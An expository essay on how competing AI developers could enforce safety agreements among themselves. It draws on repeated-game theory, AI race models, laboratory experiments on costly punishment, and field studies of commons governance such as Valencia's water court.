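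Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) shows that players can sustain as much cooperation as possible by choosing in advance the worst credible punishment for each player and starting it after any breach by that player, large or small. A player who refuses to help punish is punished next. This leaves no role for graduated sanctions. But harsh threats do no damage in Abreu's model, because players see every move, so nobody breaches and nobody has to punish. Developers who sometimes misread each other would have to carry out their threats.

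Better evidence would reduce these losses. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players agree on a pattern of conduct, continually test statistically whether the others follow it, and punish only when the test detects a deviation. One version limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, even over endless rounds, and still detects a real deviation in finite time. This could suit frequent duties such as reporting minor incidents, where a firm that reports far fewer than its peers would gradually stand out. It would be of little use against a single hidden escape.

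### Who punishes, and who forgives

Suppose confronting B would cost A $3 million in legal fees and lost goodwill, and B's better behaviour would be worth $2 million to each of A, C and D. Together the three would come out $3 million ahead. But whichever of them confronted B alone would lose $1 million, so each waits for another to do it. Theorists use the term "second-order free rider" for a firm that complies but leaves the punishing to others.

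Abreu's remedy is to punish whoever fails to punish. To apply it, the firms would have to know which members had a duty to punish and failed to, which is harder to observe than the original breach. A simpler method is for all members to pay into an enforcement fund before anyone knows who will need punishing. Matjaž Perc modelled such funds in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012). According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, he found that a fund lasts only if it also penalises non-contributors heavily enough to stop their numbers from growing. AI developers could easily penalise non-contributors, since anyone can check whether a member has paid its dues.

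Without a fund, enforcement may fall to whoever is strongest. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports experiments in which the strong member of an unequal group was far more likely than the others to punish. Among AI developers, the biggest competitor would then be the one disciplining the others.

If A catches B breaking the agreement, A also has a reason to let it off, because A earns 1 a round instead of 3 while cooperation is suspended. B can apologise and propose a fresh start, and both would gain if A agreed. But if B expects A to agree, the threat won't deter it. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin looked for punishments that the other players wouldn't want to cancel, such as one in which the violator makes amends at its own expense and the others gain.

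For developers, that suggests B should pay the others, perhaps from a deposit it gave a neutral party when it joined. This would again let A, C and D profit from accusing B, so someone else should decide whether B owes the money.

### Retaliation that endangers the public

When the cartel in Green and Porter's model punishes a suspected cheat, its customers pay lower prices. The same punishment in a safety agreement would harm the public, because in the game above A punishes B by cheating too, which for an AI developer means dropping its own safety work.

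Suppose that each developer that skips its tests causes the public an average of $10 million in harm per round. If B alone skips them for five rounds, the harm comes to $50 million. If A, C and D respond by skipping theirs for the same five rounds, the total rises to $200 million. B may suffer from the competition, but people outside the dispute suffer more. Some developers' policies still let them relax safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.

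People retaliate this way even without planning to. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants as rival AI developers. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but added to the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

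Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 players' choices from the second round on and found that people were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers hadn't set out to test for either pattern, and the players had far less at stake than a company does. AI models may be poor substitutes for human players in such studies, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopt extreme policies in the same game.

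A usable sanction should therefore leave the violator worse off without making anyone's AI less safe. A fine, a forfeited deposit or a public finding of breach can meet this requirement. Cutting B off from safety warnings does not, and neither does releasing A from its own testing duties because B neglected its tests.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a given level of ability and decides once how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the more care it took, the lower the risk of disaster for everyone. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and with more hostility between them. It can also become more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's abilities, since a team that learns it is slightly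 behind may take less care in order to catch up.

That last result concerns knowledge of a rival's ability, not its compliance, so it doesn't count against monitoring compliance. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that each team in that model makes a single choice, so nobody can observe a rival's conduct and respond. Developers might still want inspectors to report whether B ran its tests without revealing how capable B's next model is.

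*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions and rewards to a model of a longer race. Two firms compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds, and in the main example, ignoring safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast. A reckless winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Firms copy strategies that earn more. If the disaster risk is above 78%, safe development spreads by itself. If it is below 33%, both firms do better by taking the risk. Between those levels, both would do better if both were safe, but recklessness spreads.

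Copying the rival's last move, which supports cooperation in many repeated games, didn't make this race safer. The race became safer when a safe firm could give up some of its own speed to slow down a reckless one, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. This reduced recklessness in the middle range of risk even when the punisher lost as much speed as the target. Rewards that sped up a safe rival worked better than sanctions only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the rival gained much more. Unlike rewards, though, sanctions that slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low.

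*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models firms that choose whether to promise safety. Only firms that break their promise can be sanctioned. At intermediate levels of risk, this produced more safety than punishing every reckless firm, and at low levels it left firms free to take the risk. The commitment works partly by revealing which firms refuse to make it. However, when sanctions greatly harmed the punisher and had little effect on the cheater, some firms made the promise and broke it.

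Two of the assumptions matter for AI. First, in the main version of the commitment model, firms that are willing to promise safety retaliate by developing recklessly when the other side won't promise, which hurts the public. Safety results were similar when Han and colleagues had these firms stay safe regardless. Second, in both models the harm from a disaster falls on the reckless firm that caused it, and risk-taking that is "better for everyone" is better only for the firms. If a disaster also harmed the public, much less recklessness would be acceptable.

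*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both be ruined by a disaster. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms can go. Disaster becomes possible once the most advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, neither firm will hold back for long. If it is very high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. At moderate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety research can both be stable, and the threat of racing forever after any departure can hold the firms to the slower pace.

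Hidden progress weakens that threat. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, firms hold back only if the delay before a rival reacts is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies to shorten this delay. The threat they study is to race, though, so carrying it out would expose the public to the danger the firms had agreed to avoid.

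*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, and finds that faster detection isn't always an improvement. If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But if the news travels somewhat faster and each firm only partly trusts the other to be rational, each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast news removes that problem. The firms might also avoid the wait by agreeing in advance on a date to stop and having an inspector confirm that they did.

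A sanction also has to enforce the right duty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in a scenario where racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would only cut the risk to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord wouldn't slow the race, because it provides for audits but doesn't reduce what each lab gains from speed. These percentages depend on assumptions about an imagined future and aren't forecasts, but they illustrate how firms could comply fully with an agreement that doesn't address what drives the risk.

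### Whether sanctions should start low

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for gradual enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation. The regulator moves up if the firm resists and back down if it cooperates. They argued that persuasion works better when the firm knows the regulator can take severe steps.

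Starting with a mild sanction makes sense when firms differ. A private call might be enough for a developer that made an honest mistake, while another would respond only to a large loss. Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee state this point in the title of their 2013 paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. Compliance can also be a matter of degree. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* gives the example of housemates who clean the whole house, most of it, a bit or none, and observes that most models allow only two choices. Similarly, a developer that reports an incident a day late has complied more than one that never reports it.

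Mild penalties also take fewer resources to impose. *A double-edged sword*, which models criminals and several types of punisher, found that a mixture of punishers could keep crime down better than uniform punishment. One type sharply reduced the criminals' earnings, while a milder type put fewer resources into punishing and so was not outcompeted. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) studies graduated sanctions in a setting closer to AI, in which a group risks a shared loss if too few members do their part.

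Suppose the members treat a first alarm as a warning and fine a firm only if an alarm goes off in two rounds running. With the earlier values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, an honest firm then pays a fine in one round out of 100 instead of one in ten, and a firm that always cheats pays in one out of four. To deter constant cheating, the fine has to rise from 5 to 8.3, but the honest firm's average cost falls from 0.5 to 0.08 a round. However, a firm can now cheat once, or every other round, and come out ahead. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent from round to round. If B honestly reads "serious" differently from A, the same mistake will set off the alarm every time.

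That weakness is tolerable for late paperwork but not for a breach that could kill many people. Suppose a careless test has one chance in 200 of causing a catastrophe. If each of the four developers gets only a warning for its first careless test, the rule allows a total risk of about 2% before anyone faces a real penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator can also take away a licence, whereas developers acting without a regulator can expel B but can't stop it from continuing, so the pyramid would need a public authority at the top.

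An agreement can separate stopping a danger from punishing the firm that caused it. The members could require B to pause a hazardous test at once, but begin any penalty with a warning and make it depend on whether B acted in bad faith. A false alarm would then delay an honest firm without damaging its reputation, though even a short delay can be a serious disadvantage in a close race.

### When one breach could decide the race

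Every threat so far relies on B caring about what happens after it cheats. If both firms knew which round would be the last, neither would have anything to fear in that round, so both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to comply in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both would cheat from the start. Uncertainty about which round is the last prevents this, but the problem can return if one firm gains a decisive lead.

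At δ = 0.9, B loses 18 in the original game if cooperation ends permanently. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and that one secret training run would raise B's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Cheating then gains B 22 (the usual 2 plus 20 from the better odds), so B cheats even if A is certain to catch it. Whether the threat deters B therefore depends on the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the prize explicitly in its model of a frontrunner and a laggard, where the loser of a safe race gets the winner's payoff minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is small, there is little reason to race, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

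Verification may help less near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) found that it slows a race during development but introduces instability in the final "breakout" stage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives one reason, using a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1 if they race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which matters a great deal if one success could be catastrophic.

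The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a country that starts cheating later catches up with the leader faster. In Gan's example, the leader has 12 months to respond to a breach at the start of the pause but less than 6 months after two years. As the response time shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until about month 32, while doubling it would prevent any agreement from the start.

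The example uses invented payoffs and concerns governments, but its result for closely matched rivals is worrying for AI developers. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. The two can't sustain a pause at the example's monitoring costs.

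## Laboratory experiments on punishment among equals

If everyone knows that a game is ending, a self-interested player won't pay to punish a cheat, because the punishment comes too late to change anything. But participants in laboratory experiments often pay anyway. Psychologists and economists have studied this behavior since the 1980s, mostly by having students play games for small sums. They have also found several ways such punishment can leave everyone poorer.

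### The public-goods game

Most of the experiments use some version of the public-goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens, which the experimenter will exchange for cash, and privately decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes g tokens therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

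A contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. An AI developer that considers skipping a shared safety test faces the same kind of temptation.

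In the version with punishment, players then see what each of the others contributed and can pay to reduce someone's earnings. Each token spent usually takes three from the target. Suppose the three contributors each spend three tokens on the free rider, who loses 27 and ends with 17, while they end with 21 each. Free riding is no longer profitable, but the four together now have 80 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed. The group gains only if the punishment leads to higher contributions in later rounds.

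### Whether equals punish, and whether it works

Toshio Yamagishi's *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986) reports an early experiment in Japan. Players in groups of four could pay into a fund that fined whichever member had contributed least, so they had to pay for the fines before they knew who would be fined. They paid, and large fines raised cooperation. When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of North Americans, the main findings held. The North Americans trusted each other more than the Japanese players had, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions.

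In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let 112 students punish each other directly. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the others got new partners at random each round. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. The punisher paid one token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten.

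| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

If all the players had cared only about money, and had known that the others did too, every number in the table would be zero. Punished players also seemed to understand that they were expected to contribute more. In the fixed groups, 89% of the sanctions against people who had held back some tokens led the target to contribute more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

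In the opening round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round, but groups with changing members took nine rounds to do so. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) and found clear gains in earnings, because players seldom had to punish one another after the early rounds. AI developers may not have time for 50 rounds. If each serious incident counts as a round and a few happen each year, 50 rounds would take more than a decade, and the early breaches could do real damage.

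Fehr and Gächter think anger explains why people punish even when they gain nothing from it. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed 14 to 18, and the median anger rating was 6 out of 7. In a follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), 240 students never met the same partner twice, so no punisher could benefit if the target behaved better afterwards. Even so, 84% of them punished at least once.

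Anger makes members less likely to leave punishment to others, since angry students in these experiments will punish even at a loss. A chief executive might also be angry enough to do so, but would first have to explain the expense to the company's lawyers and board.

People also choose to live under sanctions once they have seen them work. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 players decide at the start of each of 30 rounds whether to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that allowed neither. Only about a third picked the group with sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group collapsed. Seven European laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants. The result held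 fully in five and more weakly in the other two.

This result is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the players could compare both groups' earnings every round. Players who avoided sanctions also got nothing from the contributions of those who accepted sanctions, whereas a developer that stays outside a safety agreement still benefits from the members' caution.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, combined 187 estimates and found that punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations. Rewards raised it by about 0.5, and the difference could be due to chance.

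### Talking as well as punishing

Real competitors can usually talk to each other, and talking matters a great deal. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated the effect of talking from the effect of punishment. In the experiment, eight players each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that, like a fishery, yielded less for everyone when the group overused it. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both.

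Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised the results together with those of a later experiment in which groups could write their own rules:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum return | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | |
| Punish only | 39%, but fees and fines used up the gain | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
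| Talk once, then punish | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | |
| Agree on their own rules and fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Had that chance but reached no agreement (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

Groups that talked before each round couldn't fine anyone, and they could see that somebody had broken a promise but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit instead. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks alone often persuaded the culprit to return to the agreement.

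The 93% for groups that wrote their own rules comes from only four groups, the ones that managed to agree, and they may have contained more cooperative people. All four also had experience of the game, including the version with fines, whereas AI developers would be writing their first rules without having seen any others fail.

Punishment does even worse in some more realistic settings. In the standard public-goods game, the tenth token contributed is worth as much as the first. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment that drops this simplification and tests peer punishment (the "swords") and informal agreements (the "covenants"). Punishment didn't raise cooperation or the yield of the shared resource, whether or not the players could also make agreements. Agreements worked better than punishment. Safety testing probably resembles this experiment,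 since the tenth test of a model is likely to reveal less than the first.

Marco Janssen got a similar result in a 2010 experiment in which players made many decisions within four-minute periods while the resource changed in real time. He reported in *Science* that costly sanctions had no positive effect but that letting players talk had a strong and lasting one, though he wasn't sure why.

These experiments suggest that A, C and D should call B, and agree on what "serious" means, before they design any fines. But the students who scolded each other could at least see the group's total after every round. If B hides its incidents, the other developers have no comparable information on which to base a complaint.

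### Revenge

In most of these experiments, players can't retaliate against whoever punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis added that option in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008). Punished players retaliated about a quarter of the time. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

AI developers' situation is closer to this version. B will usually know that A accused it, and it can retaliate by suing A, accusing A in turn, or offering jobs to A's best researchers. A could complain confidentially to a neutral body, but B would probably guess who had complained because there are only four members.

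In the shared-resource experiments, some players who had been fined retaliated without knowing who had fined them. They took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on the players who had used the resource least, because they suspected those players of imposing the fine.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) showed how damaging such punishment can be. They had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the public-goods game in fixed groups of four, with ten rounds of each version. They counted a punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment occurred in every city. It was rare in some, but in others people punished generous players as harshly as free riders.

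| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90. Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment, since players who had just been punished generally did more of it in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people punish because they want to come out ahead of others, or because they resent people whose generosity makes them look bad.

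Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people trusted the police and courts less and were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work better alongside strong legal institutions and are a poor substitute for them. The study had only one group of students per city, so the pattern could reflect some other difference between countries. If their conclusion is right, developers that want to police each other have a reason to welcome a competent public regulator.

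Honest disagreement makes revenge more likely. Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening tested this in *Normative Conflict and Feuds* (2012) by giving some players a bigger return from the project than others. Players could then disagree about whether it was fair for all to contribute equally or for all to earn equally. Punishment was much more likely to set off a chain of retaliation than when everyone had the same return. Players still cooperated, but the feuds cost them everything they gained by cooperating. B and A have this kind of dispute if they sincerely interpret "serious" differently.

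### Punishing on faulty information

Players in the standard game see exactly what everyone did, for free. *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), by Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner, tested a version in which the public record was sometimes wrong. Groups of three played 50 rounds, and in each round a player contributed either everything or nothing. When the record was unreliable, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of being listed as having contributed nothing.

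When the record was accurate, groups earned more when harsher punishment was available. When the record was faulty, ordinary punishment, which takes away three tokens for each token spent, left groups poorer than having no punishment, even after many rounds. Punishment twice as harsh increased cooperation just enough to offset its cost, so groups earned about as much as they did without punishment.

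The formula for fines under false alarms supports the same conclusion, but the members in that calculation could choose to impose no fines. The students could also choose not to punish, but they kept punishing people based on a record they knew was unreliable. Developers are therefore likely to do more good by spending money on checking what happened at B than on punishing B, at least until false alarms are rare.

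### Graduated against flat sanctions

Players punish worse offences more heavily without being told to. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, people who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. Each further token below the average added about 0.4 points. Players could not increase the penalty for repeat offenders, however, because the computer shuffled the order of the players on the screen each round to hide who had done what before.

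van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested penalties that depend on a player's record. They used a game with a shared resource and compared graduated sanctions, which grew with the player's history of breaches, with strict ones. In some groups the experimenters imposed the type of sanction and in others the players chose it. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. The evidence that sanctions work better when the players choose them was only partial.

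This is the most direct laboratory support for starting with light sanctions, an idea Ostrom took from villages and fisheries that manage shared resources. It fits the results of *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), in which a simulated planner searching for good policies arrived at graduated sanctions. But the advantage in the experiment appeared over the long term, and the players could wait for it because an early breach only reduced the group's earnings, whereas a dangerous AI test could do worse harm.

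### Paying someone else to punish

A group can also leave punishment to a central authority. In *State or Nature?* (2015), Kenju Kamei, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran let groups vote on whether to punish individually or adopt a formal scheme of automatic fines, and on how the fines would work. The formal scheme was popular and efficient when it had no up-front cost, but when groups had to pay a fixed fee for it, individual punishment was more popular and more efficient. With practice, groups also got better at setting fines that targeted free riders and were large enough to deter them.

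The fee should deter frontier developers less than it deterred the students, because a small office of inspectors would cost little compared with training one model. But the laboratory's central authority is a computer with an exact record of what everyone contributed. In *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (2016), Thomas Markussen, Putterman and Tyran made it sometimes fine full contributors or let free riders off. Both kinds of error reduced cooperation by about the same amount. A central body would therefore still need access to B's logs.

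A common enforcer would need steady funding. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski found in *An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Commons* (2012) that most players chose to pay for a common enforcer when it also punished players who cooperated but didn't pay for it. This result agrees with Perc's model of enforcement funds.

Players may refuse to set up an authority that doesn't cover everyone. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let players decide whether to join an organisation that would make its members contribute. Members could sometimes have gained even if one player stayed out and benefited without contributing, but they mostly rejected such arrangements. AI companies might be more pragmatic than the student players. If they aren't, one large developer that declines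 to join could prevent the others from setting up an authority.

### From students to companies

Companies make decisions through teams, which behave somewhat differently from individuals. Heike Auerswald, Carsten Schmidt, Marcel Thum and Gaute Torsvik compared the two in *Teams Punish Less* (2013). Teams contributed more than individuals, punished less and earned more, whether they decided unanimously or by majority. Team discussion doesn't remove emotion from these decisions, however. In a later experiment where players could also retaliate, researchers analysed the reasons for punishing and found that both punishment and retaliation were emotional responses.

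Ernst Fehr and John List recruited chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry for *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004). One player sent money to another, the experimenters increased the amount, and the second player decided how much to return. Some senders could threaten a fine if they got back too little. The executives trusted more than students did and returned more. In both groups, people returned least when the sender threatened a fine and most when the sender could have threatened one but chose not to. Most senders still made the threat. The comparison is distant because AI developers are rivals and the game had only two players, but it supports including a penalty in the agreement and not threatening it when one developer first raises a concern with another.

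Unequal size may not be a serious obstacle to enforcement among peers. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace gave some players more power to punish than others. These groups cooperated as well as equal groups with the same average power. The strong players punished more and earned more. However, the largest AI developers might be too strong for the others to punish, which was not true of any player in the experiment.

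Punishment in the laboratory is also unusually cheap relative to the loss it causes. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2008), Nikiforakis and Normann varied how much each token spent on punishment took from the target, and contributions rose with that amount. When punishment was too weak, cooperation decayed and the group would have been better off without punishment. A developer cannot reliably cost a rival $9 million by spending $3 million unless the rival has agreed in advance to pay a fine or forfeit a deposit.

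Students in these experiments won no customers by punishing a partner, but a developer might win many if its accusation delays a rival's product. Some students punished cooperators even without a commercial motive, so developers should expect more unfounded accusations than the experiments produced. The students' free riding also harmed nobody outside the group. Punishment can count as a success in an experiment when players contribute 90% of their tokens, but developers that ran 90% of their required safety tests could still miss a flaw that causes a disaster.

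## Field studies of shared resources and industry self-regulation

Farmers near Valencia, Spain, have policed one another's use of river water for more than 550 years. A farmer who loses his turn at the water may lose a crop, a much larger loss than the few tokens a student can lose in a laboratory experiment. Field studies of such communities, and of companies that promised to regulate themselves, follow peer enforcement over years, with livelihoods at stake. Causes are harder to isolate in these studies than in experiments, because the farmers and companies mostly chose their own rules.

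### Guards, fines and a weekly court

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) asked how people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or canal avoid ruining it. Her colleagues had collected references to nearly 5,000 case studies, and she picked ones that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. She chose her main examples of success because they had lasted, the youngest for over 100 years, and compared them with arrangements that had failed or looked fragile.

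In Valencia, the farmers on each of seven canals elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on that canal. When water is scarce, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer takes what his crops need, and anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives misses his turn, so the next in line waits nearby and can see what the farmer ahead of him is doing. Paid guards patrol the canals, and the farmers watch the guards too.

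Every Thursday the syndics meet outside the cathedral as a water court. They publicly question the people involved, without lawyers, and decide immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

Record books from 1443 and 1486 survive for a similar system at Castellón, in the same region. Officials imposed 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases, and other farmers started the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others were careless acts, such as flooding a road. About two-thirds of the people fined in a year offended only once.

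Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books record roughly 200 thefts, or less than one per 100 chances. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers took only about 3% of their chances to steal.

The rules allowed large fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. They adjusted the sum to the offence and probably to what the farmer could pay. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest, which rewarded people for reporting one another. But the fines were too small for anyone to make much money from false accusations.

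The fine was a few pennies, far less than a crop was worth, so a farmer who cared only about money would often have stolen. Ostrom argues that most farmers were willing to keep the rules as long as most of their neighbours did, and mainly wanted to avoid being the only honest ones. Any fine, however small, showed everyone that the guards were doing their job. The offender also lost some of his reputation in a place where he expected his grandchildren to farm. Farmers had a private reason to monitor their neighbours, because it helped them judge whether it still made sense to comply themselves.

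A heavy fine could have done harm, because someone who breaks a rule once in a desperate week may resent it and stop cooperating. The communities Ostrom studied could punish repeat offenders more severely, and some Japanese villages could banish them.

Castellón's fines were small but public. If developer A privately warns developer B about an unreported incident, developers C and D learn nothing about whether the others are keeping the agreement. A mild penalty that all four know about would be closer to Castellón's practice.

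Villagers also had to deal with honest disagreement. The Japanese village of Hirano closed its common land until an official opening day. A guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles there for their vegetable gardens before that day. They thought the headman had set the date so late that they would lose their crops. The village fined them anyway, but it took the fine in the form of a donation to the local school.

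### How often graduated sanctions accompany success

Ostrom drew eight design principles from her long-lived cases. They include clear boundaries, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, graduated sanctions, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. None of her failed cases met more than three of the principles. But the long-lived cases were bound to fit principles derived from them, so a fair test required other communities.

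Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 77 cases from later research. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it followed:

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
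| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

Graduated sanctions were about twice as common in successes as in failures, but four communities succeeded without them and seven failed with them. These figures exclude 41 of the 77 cases, which had too little information about either the sanctions or the outcome. The difference between successes and failures was much larger for monitors who answer to the users, although only nine failures had usable information on that point.

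A group may adopt a scale of penalties and not apply it. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated sanctions on paper. Only one enforced them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest well.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases and counted a community as successful only if it had also avoided serious conflict. They split some of the principles, which brought the total to 11. Successful communities followed an average of 8.7 and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Graduated sanctions were among the most important principles, but no principle was enough by itself. Only 27 cases had complete information, and the new coding didn't always match the old.

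If the same holds for AI developers, a scale of penalties will do little unless they also have monitors they trust and a way to settle disputes. However, these counts can't establish causation. People who already get along may find it easier both to agree on penalties and to protect their forest. A forest's decline can also lead to enforcement. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 forest communities in India in 2006 and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers tend to hire guards once a forest is in decline.

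### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

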